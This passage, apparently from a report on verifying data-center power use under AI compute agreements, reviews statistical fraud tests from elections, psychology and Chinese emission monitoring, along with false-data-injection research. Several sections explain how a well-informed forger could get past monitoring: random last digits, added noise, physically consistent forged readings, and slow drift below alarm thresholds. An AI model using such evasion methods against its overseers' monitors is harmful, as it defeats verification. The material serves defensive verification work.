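Real fabricators have left similar traces. Beber and Scacco describe three cases from the U.S. Office of Research Integrity, which investigates misconduct in health research. In each case, the last digits were uneven in the suspect data but not in comparable unsuspected data. All three researchers admitted wrongdoing, although one later withdrew the admission. The office also relied partly on digits in a more famous case, but an appeal overturned its findings.

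### Last-digit tests on elections

Beber and Scacco applied a last-digit test to four elections. The p-value is the probability that honest returns would have last digits at least as uneven as those observed.

| Election | Reputation | Last digits | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden 2002 | No suspicion of fraud | Even | 0.97 (zeros left out) |
| Nigeria 2003 (Plateau state) | Widespread fraud | Too many zeros | 0.01 for the ruling party's votes; below 0.0001 for the other three columns |
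| Senegal 2000 | Believed clean | Even | 0.45 and 0.80 |
| Senegal 2007 | Disputed | Too many zeros | 0.001 and 0.002 |

Officials who innocently round their counts would also produce extra zeros. Beber and Scacco reply that rounding only the totals would have left party votes that don't add up to them, but the wards with suspicious digits did not have more addition errors than others. The Senegalese comparison is also evidence against innocent rounding, since a local habit of rounding should have appeared in 2000 as well.

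Their evidence still depends heavily on the zeros. Without them, the p-value for Nigeria rises to 0.11, which is not significant. The Nigerian returns also had at least as many repeated digits as chance predicts, although the experiments suggest that forgers avoid repeats.

Mack and Stoetzer (2019), in *Election fraud, digit tests and how humans fabricate vote counts*, tested the method on forgeries of known extent. Each of 104 participants received genuine results from 90 Canadian polling stations and altered them so that a chosen party won, with a financial reward for doing so inconspicuously. According to the researchers' summary, *Detecting election fraud*, the last-digit test detected 21% of the manipulations, but only one of 26 when the task was to win by a small margin. Participants avoided 0 and 5, a bias in the opposite direction from the extra zeros in Nigeria.

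The test missed so much because participants didn't rewrite everything. Some altered a few important stations, some changed only the leading digits, and some swapped the votes of two parties. A host could do the same by editing only the hours of highest load, by changing 97.42 MW to 57.42 MW, or by exchanging the records of two halls.

### Whole-number percentages

Kobak and colleagues looked for whole-number percentages in seven Russian federal elections from 2000 to 2012, each with about 95,000 polling stations. Officials had not written down these percentages, so the researchers calculated each station's turnout and winner's share and checked whether either was within 0.05 percentage points of a whole number. About 19% of stations should qualify by chance, though small stations alter that figure. To allow for this, the researchers simulated each election 10,000 times, with voters at every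 station choosing independently at the rates reported there.

The counts for Russia's 2000 and 2003 elections fell within the simulated range. From 2004 on, the real count exceeded all 10,000 simulations, by around 1,000 stations in a typical election and nearly 2,000 in 2008. Most of the excess came from 15 of Russia's 83 regions and from percentages above 70, with the largest spikes at multiples of five. There was no excess in elections in Spain, Germany and Poland, or at half-integer percentages in Russia.

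Lazy rounding doesn't explain the excess well, because the stations' paper reports contained only ballot counts, and an official usually had to write a count that wasn't round to reach exactly 85% turnout. Excluding stations whose counts ended in zero reduced the excess only slightly.

Even strong evidence that fraud occurred does not show how large it was. Kobak and colleagues point out that a dishonest station may report some genuine votes, or a percentage that isn't round. In *On statistical researches of parliament elections in the Russian Federation, 04.12.2011*, Neretin (2012) accepts that statistics prove falsification in the 2011 election but argues that they support only a lower estimate near 1%.

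An analyst calculates a data center's PUE from metered power, so the values at an honest site should not favor round numbers. A forger who wants the site to look normal might choose a PUE of exactly 1.20 and calculate the total power from it. If the true PUE varies between 1.15 and 1.25, about 876 of the 8,760 hourly values in a year should fall within 0.0005 of a whole hundredth. An excess of 100 hours would be about 3.6 standard deviations, if the hours are independent at that level of detail. The analyst should exclude quantities that equipment holds at a chosen value, such as supply water at 24.0 °C, because those are round at honest sites too.

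### Last digits in telemetry

Ordinary instruments and software can also make last digits unevenly distributed. If a meter measures in steps of 0.04 MW and the log keeps two decimals, every reading ends in an even digit. If a thermometer reports whole degrees Fahrenheit and software converts them to Celsius with one decimal, the last digit is never 5. With 1,000 such temperatures, χ² would average at least 111, well above the 1% threshold of 21.7 for a test of all ten digits. If a spreadsheet stores 61.30 as 61.3, the analyst reads the last digit as 3 instead of 0. The analyst can use the raw signals and conversion settings in the data request to identify these effects before running a test.

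Many channels also vary too little for a last-digit test. A water temperature logged to 0.1 °C that varies by only 0.3 °C covers about three units of the last digit, well short of the ten that Beber and Scacco recommend. Power logged to the nearest kilowatt at a 60 MW site should easily vary enough.

The threshold also assumes that readings are independent, which successive readings may not be. A steady load logged once a second to the nearest 0.1 MW might read 60.3 for a whole minute, which gives the analyst one independent observation instead of 60. If every value repeats 60 times, χ² is 60 times as large, and a genuine record would average about 540. The analyst can keep one reading every ten minutes, which yields about 1,000 readings in a week and 10,000 in ten weeks. Data in whole kilowatts may avoid the problem, because if random noise changes each reading by tens of kilowatts, the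 last digits are nearly independent even when the load is not.

Scaling leaves last digits evenly distributed, but scaling readings that are already rounded can leave another pattern. If software multiplies whole-kilowatt readings by 0.6 and rounds the results, multiples of 3 appear half as often as their neighbors. A genuine unit conversion can leave a similar pattern, so the analyst has to compare any such pattern with the declared conversions. The host can avoid the pattern by scaling the raw signal before it is rounded.

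### How many readings the test needs

Suppose a forger invents every reading and ends 13% of them in 0, with the other nine digits equally common at about 9.7% each. The contribution to χ² grows with the number of readings N:

extra χ² = N × [(0.13 − 0.10)² / 0.10 + 9 × (0.0967 − 0.10)² / 0.10] ≈ 0.01 × N

The test statistic averages 9 for a genuine record, compared with 19 for the forged record at 1,000 readings and 109 at 10,000. The table gives detection rates at a false-alarm rate of about 1%.

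| | 1,000 independent readings | 10,000 independent readings |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros expected in an honest record | 100, give or take 9.5 | 1,000, give or take 30 |
| Zeros in the forged record | 130 | 1,300 |
| Detected by a chi-square test of all ten digits | 33% | Nearly always |
| Detected by counting only zeros | 76% | Nearly always |

Counting only zeros works better with 1,000 readings because chance variation in the other digits no longer hides the excess. But the analyst has to choose that test before seeing the data, because testing whichever digit looks worst would raise the false-alarm rate to nearly 10%.

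The test quickly loses power as the host edits fewer readings. If the host rewrites only the busiest tenth of a year's hourly readings, again with 13% zeros, zeros make up 10.3% of the full file, and the chi-square test catches the forgery about 2% of the time. Detection rises to 27% if the analyst tests only the 876 edited hours. The analyst might use weather records or satellite passes to choose which hours to test, provided they choose without looking at the digits.

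Larger samples also make the test more likely to detect harmless quirks in genuine meters. If a genuine meter ended 11% of its readings in 0, a test with 10,000 readings would flag it more than a third of the time. It is therefore safer to compare the record with digits from the same meter during the baseline visit than to assume that each digit appears 10% of the time.

### Where digit tests are useful

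Digit tests work best on numbers that someone typed or wrote, such as monthly water summaries, fuel records, water treatment logs and tables of declared jobs. Even in these records, uneven digits don't prove dishonesty, because people also favor certain digits when they honestly read a gauge. For example, a technician may round a tower conductivity of 1,987 to 2,000.

Too many zeros and too few repeated digits are much stronger evidence of human editing when the host says a machine produced the numbers. If a file supposedly came straight from a power meter and its conversion settings don't explain the pattern, a person probably edited it. A host that rewrote a full year of hourly readings by hand would change 8,760 numbers, enough for the test to detect the 13% bias almost every time.

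A host can pass last-digit tests by using software to add a random last digit to every number. Scaled, copied and simulated readings can all have normal last digits, and scaled job totals can still follow Benford's law. Digit tests can therefore catch hand-edited tables and summaries but will usually miss numbers produced by software, which a host would probably use to falsify second-by-second telemetry.

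## Tests on noise, thresholds and repeated patterns

Digit tests examine one numeral at a time and don't account for the order of the readings. Real instruments also leave patterns across successive readings and between channels that are harder to fake. An analyst can look for these patterns in the host's records alone, though a baseline from the same instruments makes every test stronger.

### What a genuine sensor record contains

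| Feature | Test | What failure looks like | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (the instrument reports in fixed steps) | Find the smallest common gap between distinct values | The step doesn't match the data sheet | New sensor or changed range setting |
| Noise level | Take the standard deviation of the changes between neighboring readings and divide by √2 | Much less scatter than at the baseline visit | Firmware update that filters readings |
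| Correlation between successive readings | Compare each reading with the one before it | Water temperature jumps at random, or power moves too smoothly | Filtering, or interpolation across an outage |
| Drift | Plot the ratio of two instruments on the same pipe or cable over months | The ratio never wanders, or doesn't jump on the day of a recalibration | Instruments that reset their own zero |
| Gaps | Compare the times of outages with the load | Outages cluster in busy hours | Loggers that overheat under heavy load |
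| Shared disturbances | Correlate channels after removing slow trends | Channels that should move together don't | Clocks that disagree |

Quantization can reveal the factor by which a host scaled its data. If a meter reads in steps of 10 kW and software multiplies each reading by 0.6, the results are spaced 6 kW apart. A replacement sensor could also change the step size, but the maintenance log should then show a replacement on the date of the change. The host can hide the steps by adding a little random noise before rounding.

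Scaling also shrinks the noise. Some of the noise comes from the instrument's own electronics and doesn't depend on the load, so a record scaled by 0.6 has 40% less of it than the baseline. The host may blame a firmware update that smooths the readings. A filter that averages each reading with the two before it would cut the noise by 42%, but it would also give the noise in neighboring readings a correlation of 0.67, because they share two of their three inputs. Scaling doesn't change the correlation between neighboring readings. This test fails if the meter averages separate batches of fast readings internally, which cuts the noise without correlating neighboring readings, so the analyst also needs the firmware history.

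A forger who adds fresh random noise to every reading makes slow-changing channels vary too much from one reading to the next. At the example facility, a 0.3 K jump in return-water temperature implies a 3 MW change in heat. A temperature record that jumps that much every ten seconds while the power record stays steady is hard to believe.

The analyst tests gaps by counting outages instead of missing hours, since one fault can remove many hours. Suppose a record has 20 outages, and eight of them began in the busiest tenth of the year's hours, as judged from an outside record. If outages began at random times, about one such record in 2,400 would have eight or more in those busy hours. The host could still be honest if heavy load caused the outages.

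### Variance that is too small

People who invent data often make separate groups too similar, because they underestimate how much small samples differ by chance. Simonsohn (2012), in *Just post it*, used this pattern to detect two cases in psychology from published averages and standard deviations. The journal version calls them cases of "suspected fraud".

The first was a 2011 paper by Sanna and colleagues, who claimed that people behave more kindly when they are higher up. In one experiment, participants went up onto a theater stage, went down into the orchestra pit, or stayed where they were. They then poured hot sauce for another person to eat. The group averages were about 40, 86 and 66 grams, but the standard deviations were nearly identical, at 25.09, 24.58 and 25.65. Simonsohn measured this similarity with a ratio:

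Ψ = standard deviation of the groups' standard deviations / standard error of one standard deviation

The standard error is roughly the standard deviation divided by √(2n), where n is the size of each group. With 15 people per group it is 4.58, and the three standard deviations differ by only 0.54, so Ψ is about 12%. Simonsohn then simulated the experiment 100,000 times, giving all three groups the same true standard deviation. This assumption favors the researchers because the true standard deviations of real groups can only differ more. Only 1.3% of the simulations were as uniform as the published result. For the paper's other two experiments, the shares were 5.3% and 2.6%. Averaged over all three experiments, Ψ was 17.4%, and 15 of 100,000 simulated papers had a value that low.

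Simonsohn had chosen the test after noticing the similarity, which makes a small probability weaker evidence, so he applied it to other papers. An earlier paper by Sanna and colleagues gave a far smaller probability, less than one in 58 billion. In a comparison of small sets of groups, all 17 sets from Sanna's work had a Ψ of 25% or less, compared with four of 39 from other authors.

In the second case, Smeesters and a co-author gave a 20-question quiz to 169 people in 12 groups. The researchers expected six groups to score high and six to score low, but the averages within each set of six were too close together. Only 21 of 100,000 simulations produced averages that close. Smeesters told investigators that he might have miscoded some answers, but Simonsohn replied that coding errors add noise, and the data had too little.

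In both cases, the statistics raised suspicion and the raw data strengthened it. Simonsohn checked for reporting errors and ruled out odd distributions as the cause by rerunning the simulations on the researchers' own observations. University committees then investigated, and both researchers resigned. Excessive similarity doesn't always mean fabrication. Data Colada, the blog to which Simonsohn contributes, accepts that the geneticist Gregor Mendel's results have the same anomaly but finds the case against him unconvincing.

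An analyst can apply Ψ to the summaries that a host submits. Suppose four halls report daily peak power for 30 days, with standard deviations of 1.02, 1.01, 1.03 and 1.02 MW. The standard error of each standard deviation is about 1.02/√60, or 0.13 MW, and Ψ is about 6%. If the halls were independent, their standard deviations would be this similar about three times in 10,000. But halls that share a training job or a load balancer aren't independent, and their real standard deviations could be almost identical. The analyst should therefore check how the host assigned the work before running the test.

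Telemetry can have low variance for legitimate reasons that don't apply to a quiz, such as filtering, interpolation, and loggers that store a value only when it changes. A careful forger can also pass the test by using software to draw random noise with a fixed standard deviation, because the daily standard deviations then differ by as much as chance predicts and Ψ falls in its expected range. That record may still differ from the baseline, because the noise of real meters varies with temperature, age and load, and from meter to meter.

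### Residuals that are not noise

The heat balance gives a more demanding variance test, because its residual combines the errors of several instruments. Suppose the host reports 60 MW, a coolant flow that scatters by 0.5%, and a 10 K temperature rise that scatters by 0.05 K. The calculated heat should then scatter around the reported power by about 0.4 MW. If a forger calculates the flow column from the power column and then rounds it to whole kilograms per second, the scatter is only about 12 kW, roughly 1/35 of what the instruments should produce.

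The analyst can also look for patterns in the residual by correlating it with its own previous value, the load, and the time of day. Among 1,000 independent readings, a chance correlation should rarely exceed 0.1. If the host lowers the power record only in busy hours and does not alter the cooling record to match, the residual will rise and fall with the load. Genuine residuals also have some structure, for example when afternoon sun warms a pipe or the water lags behind a change in power, so here too the baseline is a better standard than pure noise.

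### Missing correlation between channels

Simonsohn found another suspicious pattern in a later Smeesters study that asked people how much they would pay for each of two nearly identical T-shirts. People who offer more for one shirt should usually offer more for the other. The two offers had a correlation of 0.80 when Simonsohn ran the survey himself, but −0.67 in Smeesters's data. In another suspect data set, Data Colada found a correlation of −0.27 between ratings of shame and embarrassment, and about zero between fear and anxiety.

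Facility channels share disturbances in the same way. If two distribution units feed one training job, their power has a common swing plus some independent noise, and the expected correlation is:

correlation = S² / (S² + N²)

The correlation between two units' readings is S²/(S² + N²), where S is the standard deviation of their common swing and N is that of each unit's own noise. If the swing is three times the noise, the correlation is 0.9. If a forger generates the two series separately, the correlation will be within about 0.1 of zero for 1,000 independent readings. The forger can raise it by adding one common series to every unit, but then all pairs of units have about the same correlation. In a real building, units on the same transformer or the same job should correlate more strongly with each other than with the rest, and 50 units give 1,225 pairs to compare.

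A clock fault can make an honest site fail this test. If one unit's clock is off by half a cycle, or 0.56 seconds at 0.9 hertz, its swings appear opposite to its neighbor's and the correlation becomes negative. The analyst should shift one series against the other to find the best match before concluding anything. A constant offset suggests a clock fault, but if the two series don't match at any shift, the failure needs another explanation.

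Separate warning signs are stronger evidence if they are independent. Smeesters's quiz scores were also too evenly spread within groups, with spreads that even occurring in only 21 of 100,000 simulations. Simonsohn checked whether this was the same anomaly as the first and found that the two measures had a correlation of only about 0.16 in the simulations. An analyst can check telemetry the same way by running both tests on many simulated or baseline records and measuring how correlated the results are. For example, a single filter would often cause both low noise and high correlation between neighboring readings.

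### Repeated and rescaled segments

A copied segment includes the original's noise, which makes it easier to find than its overall shape would suggest. The analyst subtracts a moving average from the record to leave only the fast fluctuations, then correlates each hour with every other hour. Correlation does not depend on scale, so the test finds a copy that the host has multiplied by 0.6 as easily as an exact one.

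An hour of one-second data has 3,600 readings. If they are independent, two unrelated hours will have a correlation of zero, give or take 0.017. A year contains about 500 trillion pairs of starting times, so some unrelated pairs will match fairly well by chance, and the analyst needs a threshold of about 0.14 to keep the chance of any false match near 1%. If a forger copies an hour and adds fresh noise as large as the original noise, the copy still has a correlation of 0.71 with its source. Getting the correlation below 0.14 would take about seven times the original noise, and the copy would then fail the noise-level test.

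A search for repeated patterns can find a copy only if the file also contains the original. If a host copies readings from another site, or from a period it never submitted, the search will find no match, though grid-frequency matching may still reveal the wrong date. Readings that depend on one another also raise the threshold, because they contain less independent information.

Genuine records can repeat too. Logging software may send a block of data twice after a network failure, and an hour of local time occurs twice when clocks go back in autumn. A test job that runs every night produces readings with the same overall shape, but the noise in them should differ.

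Duplicates can also appear in paperwork. Caixin's *How A Corrupt Testing System Left Pollution Unchecked in China* describes an inspection of private environmental laboratories in Guangdong province after a written complaint. According to the head of one testing company, inspectors found records that put the same detection equipment in different places at the same time, and reports that didn't match the original records. A data-center inspector could check whether any chip serial number or portable test instrument is recorded in two places at once.

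### Bunching below a limit

If crossing a limit has unwelcome consequences, some hosts will report values just under it. The record then has too many readings right below the limit and too few right above, a pattern economists call bunching.

The best-studied example is the index limit of 100 for a "blue-sky day", which Stoerk examined in Beijing. Cities earned full marks for air quality if at least 85% of days qualified. Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *Effortless Perfection*, obtained daily pollutant concentrations for 113 cities from 2001 to 2010. They estimated how common readings were just above the limit (f₊) and just below it (f₋), using a separate smooth curve on each side, and calculated:

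θ = ln f₊ − ln f₋

If nobody manipulates the data, θ should be near zero. For coarse particles (PM10), θ was significantly negative in 61 cities, or 55% of the sample. At the 5% level, about six cities would fail by chance. There was no such evidence for sulfur dioxide or nitrogen dioxide. These pollutants rarely kept a city from having a blue-sky day, so officials had little reason to alter those readings.

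They tested concentrations because the distribution of index values can jump even when the readings are honest, since the formula that converts concentration to index changes slope at certain points. For sulfur dioxide, honest index values just above 100 would be three times as common as those just below. *Gaming in Air Pollution Data*, an earlier study, used the published index and found a discontinuity in 37 large cities. That finding probably still holds, because particles caused about 74% of the days that missed the standard and the particle formula doesn't change slope at 100. For the same reason, any verifier who uses a formula to convert power into computation should test the power readings themselves.

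Ghanem and Zhang also distinguish bunching from a sharp break. A city can shut factories to stay under the limit, which produces many true readings somewhat below it. But nobody controls the weather, so the distribution of true readings should have no sudden break at the limit. Like Stoerk's tests, their test would miss a shift of the whole distribution, such as a fixed amount subtracted every day. It also doesn't measure how much a city cheated. *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation* (Ghanem, Shen and Zhang, 2020) estimates that manipulation accounted for 4–16.8% of Beijing's reported blue-sky days each year.

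A city could also gain a blue-sky day by discarding its worst hours and blaming faulty equipment, because the rules required only 12 hours of valid particle readings a day. An agreement that limits average power should therefore state how to treat missing hours. For instance, counting each one at the site's full capacity would remove the benefit of deleting a peak.

Suppose an agreement limits hourly IT power to 90 MW. At some site, true power falls in the half megawatt below the limit for 400 hours in a year and in the half megawatt above it for 375. If the host falsifies a fifth of the higher readings to put them just below the limit, the counts become 475 and 300. The log ratio of the higher group's count to the lower group's drops from −0.06 to −0.46, a change of more than five standard errors. If the load changes so slowly that four neighboring hours amount to one independent observation,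 the change is about 2.7 standard errors.

The argument about the weather doesn't carry over, because a data center can control its power closely. If an operator caps power at 89.9 MW, honest records will show a cliff at the limit. The analyst needs other channels to distinguish a real cap from edited numbers. A capped training job runs more slowly, so its iteration cadence should fall when the site reaches the limit, and the heat in the water should level off. In an edited record, the cadence and the heat may continue as if the load had kept rising.

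A limit on the computation in a single training run would be still harder to enforce this way, since developers choose the size of each run. Suppose that, of 15 declared runs close to a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, 12 are slightly below it and three slightly above. If runs were equally likely to land on either side, 12 or more of the 15 would fall below the threshold about 1.8% of the time. The imbalance might come from false declarations, but it might equally come from developers planning their runs to avoid the rule, which could be legal. The result is best used to decide which runs to examine first.

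### Falsified emission monitors in China

China's system for monitoring factory chimneys is the closest large-scale parallel to the telemetry an AI agreement would collect. Instruments at each plant measure pollutants continuously and upload the readings, but the regulated company runs the plant and usually pays to maintain the instruments. Dialogue Earth reports that the system covers around 25,000 major polluters, responsible for over 75% of the country's industrial emissions.

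Between February 15 and March 18, 2017, China's environment ministry checked 8,500 businesses in 18 heavily polluted northern cities. According to Caixin's *Northern China Chokes on Fake Emissions Data* (2017), inspectors found that over 3,100 of them, about 36%, had altered real-time data. They caught a porcelain maker whose altered monitor gave a negative reading for sulfur dioxide, and a glass company that had hired an unlicensed device manufacturer to change its readings. The 36% figure isn't an estimate for China as a whole, because the ministry chose some of the country's worst-polluted cities.

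*Typical problems and intelligent recognition of flue gas continuous emissions monitoring* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026), written by staff at an energy company's monitoring center, lists ways companies falsify emissions data. Companies build bypass pipes, dilute or filter the sample, change the conversion formula, enter the wrong cross-section for the chimney, label violations as abnormal operation, and turn surveillance cameras away. Some of these methods leave the noise in the data looking natural. If a data-center host routes 40% of its cooling water around a flow meter, the meter correctly records the rest, and a noise test would find little wrong.

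Their warning signs overlap with the tests above. They advise checking values that stay constant, fluctuations that are too regular, a chimney that reads lower than identical ones, and readings that don't respond when production changes. Each can have an innocent cause. For example, a sampling tube that isn't hot enough collects condensation and clogs, which makes one chimney look unusually clean.

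Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, studied 256 coal plants in four provinces around July 2014, when stricter limits took effect. They compared the monitors with an outside measurement, satellite readings of sulfur dioxide within 35 km of each plant. To limit the influence of other power plants, they used only 35 plants, each with at least half the generating capacity in its circle. The paper gives the changes as logarithms, and the table converts them to percentages.

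| Region | New limit (old limit 400 mg/m³) | Change in monitor readings | Change in satellite readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less polluted | 200 mg/m³ | −28% | −19% |
| Most polluted ("key" regions) | 50 mg/m³ | −40% | About 0 |

If the satellite readings had followed the monitors as closely in the key regions as they did elsewhere, they would have shown a fall of about 28%. The actual estimate is more than three standard errors from that. But the key-region result comes from 190 monthly observations, probably from only seven or eight plants, so it is less certain than the standard error suggests. Karplus and colleagues think falsification is plausible, but say companies may instead have moved production to units without monitors, in which case every reading was true. The satellite data therefore revealed a discrepancy for a group of plants but did not prove which ones had cheated, or how.

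The gaps in the monitor data also suggest falsification. In the key regions, plants often reported much better compliance after gaps averaging 19 days. In other regions, readings before and after a gap were similar. Penalties for falsifying data had historically been lower than those for exceeding the limit, which gave plants that couldn't comply a reason to forge their data.

Several groups have tried to find falsifiers automatically. Li's *Using AI to Identify Fraudulent Environmental Reporting* describes a model that used 18 months of data from more than 7,000 factories. It measured the share of each factory's record that was suspicious, such as abnormal levels, zeros, missing values or unusual fluctuations. Chang, Huang and colleagues explain in *Efficient Detection of Environmental Violators* that they trained the models on the monitor data combined with a public record of punished violators.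 That record omits violators nobody caught, so the training data labelled some dishonest factories as honest.

Ministry inspectors then visited the five factories the model ranked as most suspicious:

- A steel maker had a hidden break in its sampling intake, which let in air and diluted the pollutants.
- One company could not explain its readings.
- Two had replaced their monitors just before the visit, perhaps because someone had warned them.
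- One had upgraded its equipment and really did pollute less.

Li counts four successes among the five factories selected with the model, but inspectors confirmed falsification at only one. If 36% of factories cheated, as in the 2017 inspections, five random visits would find at least one falsifier about 90% of the time. The 36% rate may be too high for the whole country, but a test this small can't show that the model beats chance.

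Xu, Shi and colleagues (2025) take a narrower approach in *Machine learning classifiers to detect data pattern change*, using one chemical industrial park as their example. Their classifiers check for a change in the pattern of a monitor's data, which suits a plant that starts cheating partway through a record. If a plant cheated from its first day, there would be no honest pattern for comparison. A new sensor or production process could also change the pattern without any cheating. Results from one park also provide little evidence about error rates elsewhere.

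Independent checks on the instruments have had broader effects. *Monitoring by Monitoring* (2026) examines a data quality control system that introduced third-party audits of emission monitors. Manipulation fell afterward. Reported concentrations rose at first, which suggests that companies had been underreporting, and later declined along with pollution in the surrounding air. Reported particle pollution also rose after 123 cities switched to automatic monitoring, and Greenstone, He, Jia and Liu used that rise to estimate earlier manipulation, according to a summary by the American Economic Association.

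A verifier can build this comparison into an agreement by recording the host's own readings until the day it installs a trusted meter. At the example facility, if the host were telling the large lie, reported IT power would jump from 60 to 100 MW overnight. An honest replacement can also cause a jump, but ordinary calibration errors are a few percent, and running the old and new meters side by side for a month would measure them. A host with enough warning could raise its reported load gradually beforehand and attribute the increase to growth. It would then have to explain why its water use and grid intake had not grown too, or falsify those records to match.

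## What a well-informed forger can still do

Most of the tests above catch a careless or hurried host. A state with good engineers can learn every published test, build a simulator of its own facility, and run the tests on a forged record before submitting it. Security researchers have studied this kind of adversary in power grids and water plants for more than a decade, and their results show how much of the checking still works against it.

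### False readings that fit the physics

A power grid has more meters than its operators strictly need, so they can check the readings against one another. They write:

z = Hx + e

Here x lists the n unknown quantities that describe the grid's state, z lists the m meter readings, e lists the meters' errors, and H is a table of coefficients determined by how the lines connect. The operators calculate x̂, the state that best fits the readings, and raise an alarm if the residual, z − Hx̂, exceeds a threshold.

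Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that this check has a blind spot. Suppose a forger wants to shift the estimated state by some amount c, and therefore adds Hc to the readings. The best-fitting state moves to x̂ + c, and the residual becomes:

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The forged readings have the same residual as the true readings, so lowering the threshold doesn't help. They are what untampered meters would have shown in a different, physically possible state.

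In the smallest example, an electricity meter and a heat meter both measure one unknown, the example facility's IT power. If we ignore any heat that bypasses the water, the best estimate of that power is the average of the two readings.

| | Electricity meter | Heat meter | Best estimate | Residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest readings | 100.6 MW | 99.4 MW | 100 MW | +0.6 and −0.6 MW |
| Host lowers both by 40 MW | 60.6 MW | 59.4 MW | 60 MW | +0.6 and −0.6 MW |
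| Host lowers only the electricity reading | 60.6 MW | 99.4 MW | 80 MW | −19.4 and +19.4 MW |

If the verifier owns the heat meter, the host can change only the electricity reading. Leaving the residuals unchanged would require lowering both readings by the same amount, so any falsification larger than the meters' errors will show up in the residuals.

One trusted sensor is enough here because there is only one unknown. Liu and colleagues prove that in a system with m meters and n unknowns, a forger who controls at least m − n + 1 meters can always find false readings that pass. The example facility has eight channels and four quantities that the host can choose freely, so a host that controls any five channels can alter some of them without unbalancing the equations. If four well-chosen channels are trusted, the host can't alter any of the others without unbalancing the equations. If the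 verifier cares only about IT power, a trusted meter on the IT supply is enough, as are trusted readings of both coolant flow and temperature rise. A trusted grid meter is enough only if the verifier also knows how much power the site generates for itself.

Which meters a forger controls matters more than how many. Liu and colleagues simulated attacks on standard test grids, the largest with 1,122 meters. An attacker who could choose the most vulnerable meters needed only four to introduce some error, and an ordinary computer of the time found a suitable attack on the largest grid in about 0.1 seconds. When the attacker controlled a random 30% of that grid's meters, an attack existed about 60% of the time, so securing a random 70% would have protected the grid less than half the time.

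Liu and colleagues stress that these attacks are difficult in practice because an outsider has to learn the grid's configuration and tamper with its meters. A data-center host faces neither obstacle, since it has its own piping and wiring diagrams and controls its own instruments. Their proof covers only a simplified, linear model of a grid. In *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, Xiao and Weng (2026) extend the result to the full nonlinear equations for alternating current and conclude that operators need defenses beyond checking whether measurements agree.

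A conservation law still restricts a forger who controls only some of the sensors. Mogollon Gutierrez, Ghasemi and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow*, studied counters that record people walking through Melbourne. Their forger knew the whole detection model and could optimize against it. Requiring that people don't appear or vanish at street corners reduced the worst error the forger could cause. The reduction was 54% when the forger controlled one counter, but only 19% when it controlled a third of them. Pedestrian counts are much noisier than electricity readings, and the counters covered about 1% of the street segments, so the percentages won't carry over to a data center. The protection will probably still weaken as the forger controls more instruments, because fewer true readings remain for the forged ones to match.

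### Staying below the alarm threshold

Even a trusted sensor has errors, and a forger can hide a small change to the readings within them. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) studied how much harm such a forger can do. (Industrial control systems are the computers that run equipment such as pumps and valves.) They assumed that the forger knows the model, the test and the threshold, and never sets off an alarm. Because the detection rate is then zero by definition, they measured how far the forger could push a reading from the true value in a given time, and compared that with how often the test raised false alarms.

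They compared two kinds of test. A stateless test looks at each residual separately and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold τ. A stateful test keeps a running total S, which it updates with each new residual r:

new S = max(0, S + |r| − δ)

The allowance δ is slightly larger than a typical residual at an honest site, so S stays near zero there. The alarm sounds when S exceeds τ. A forger facing a stateless test can be wrong by τ at every reading, but a stateful test adds up small errors, so once S has reached τ the forger can be wrong by only δ each time.

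| Setting | What limited the forger |
|---|---|
| Acidity control in a room-sized water treatment plant | With a linear model of the process, the forger could push the water to a damaging acidity in under 3 minutes. With the best nonlinear model, it took over 5 minutes. |
| A water tank in the same plant | With a stateless test, the forger could make the tank overflow. A stateful test prevented this at a cost of one false alarm about every 170 minutes. |
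| Signals recorded at a working U.S. water utility | A stateful test allowed smaller errors than a stateless one, and a model of two related signals allowed smaller errors than a model of one. |
| Simulated control of a power grid's frequency | A model that included the control commands allowed errors about ten times smaller than a model based on past readings alone. |

These limits only slow the forger down. Urbina and colleagues concede that, given enough time, the forger could reach the damaging acidity under any of their models. This is possible because each prediction starts from earlier readings, which the forger has already falsified. Suppose a verifier predicts the example facility's hourly power from the previous hour and tolerates a steady drift of 0.1 MW an hour. The host could then reach the large lie in 400 hours, or about 17 days.

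Comparing each report with a trusted measurement prevents this, because it tests the whole gap between them, not only the latest change. Suppose the verifier uses its own instruments to measure the heat in the coolant to within 2.8 MW, and flags any report more than 6.5 MW below that measurement. About 1% of honest hosts would fail this check.

| IT power concealed | GPUs it could run | Time for 10²⁶ operations | Chance of detection |
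|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 MW | 780 | 170 days | 9% |
| 6.5 MW | 1,800 | 73 days | 50% |
| 10 MW (small lie) | 2,800 | 48 days | 89% |
| 40 MW (large lie) | 11,100 | 12 days | Nearly always |

A stateful test can't correct a constant error in the flow meter, so a host that conceals 2.8 MW might go undetected for years. Better instruments would reduce how much the host could hide. If the verifier had independent meters in ten halls and a total error of 0.9 MW, a host that misreported by that amount would conceal about 250 GPUs. Those GPUs would need about a year and a half to do the same computation.

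### What later work found

Some detectors fail against much less capable forgers. Erba and Tippenhauer (2020), in *No Need to Know Physics*, tested four published detectors with false signals that required no knowledge of the process, such as a constant value or a replay of old readings. Three failed. One of these, from Urbina and colleagues' study, was applied to a single pressure sensor in a simulated water network. It flagged 28% of the abnormal readings before the forgery and none when the sensor reported a constant. The comparison is imperfect because Erba and Tippenhauer had to rebuild two of the detectors from their published descriptions, and for one of these they couldn't reproduce the original results on two of the data sets.

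The detector that held up compared three sensors with one another and with their own values 100 time steps earlier. It still caught 96% of the abnormal readings when the forger replayed old data for one sensor, 77% for two, and none for all three. When Erba and Tippenhauer removed either the comparison between sensors or the comparison over time, a constant signal defeated the detector.

Checks also can't cover equipment that nobody measures. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) describes an audit by Cho and colleagues of the 36 attacks in a widely used data set from a water-treatment testbed. Rules derived from the plant's normal behavior flagged only 13 to 16 of the attacks, missing those on stages without meters and those that stayed within normal noise.

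Fingerprinting sensors by their noise seems more promising, but it works best against an intruder who can't reproduce that noise. A study listed on the research portal CPS-VO identified many individual sensors by their noise with over 90% accuracy, and detected attacks designed never to trigger a statistical alarm. A host, however, owns the sensors and has years of their readings, so it can put genuine noise into a forged record.

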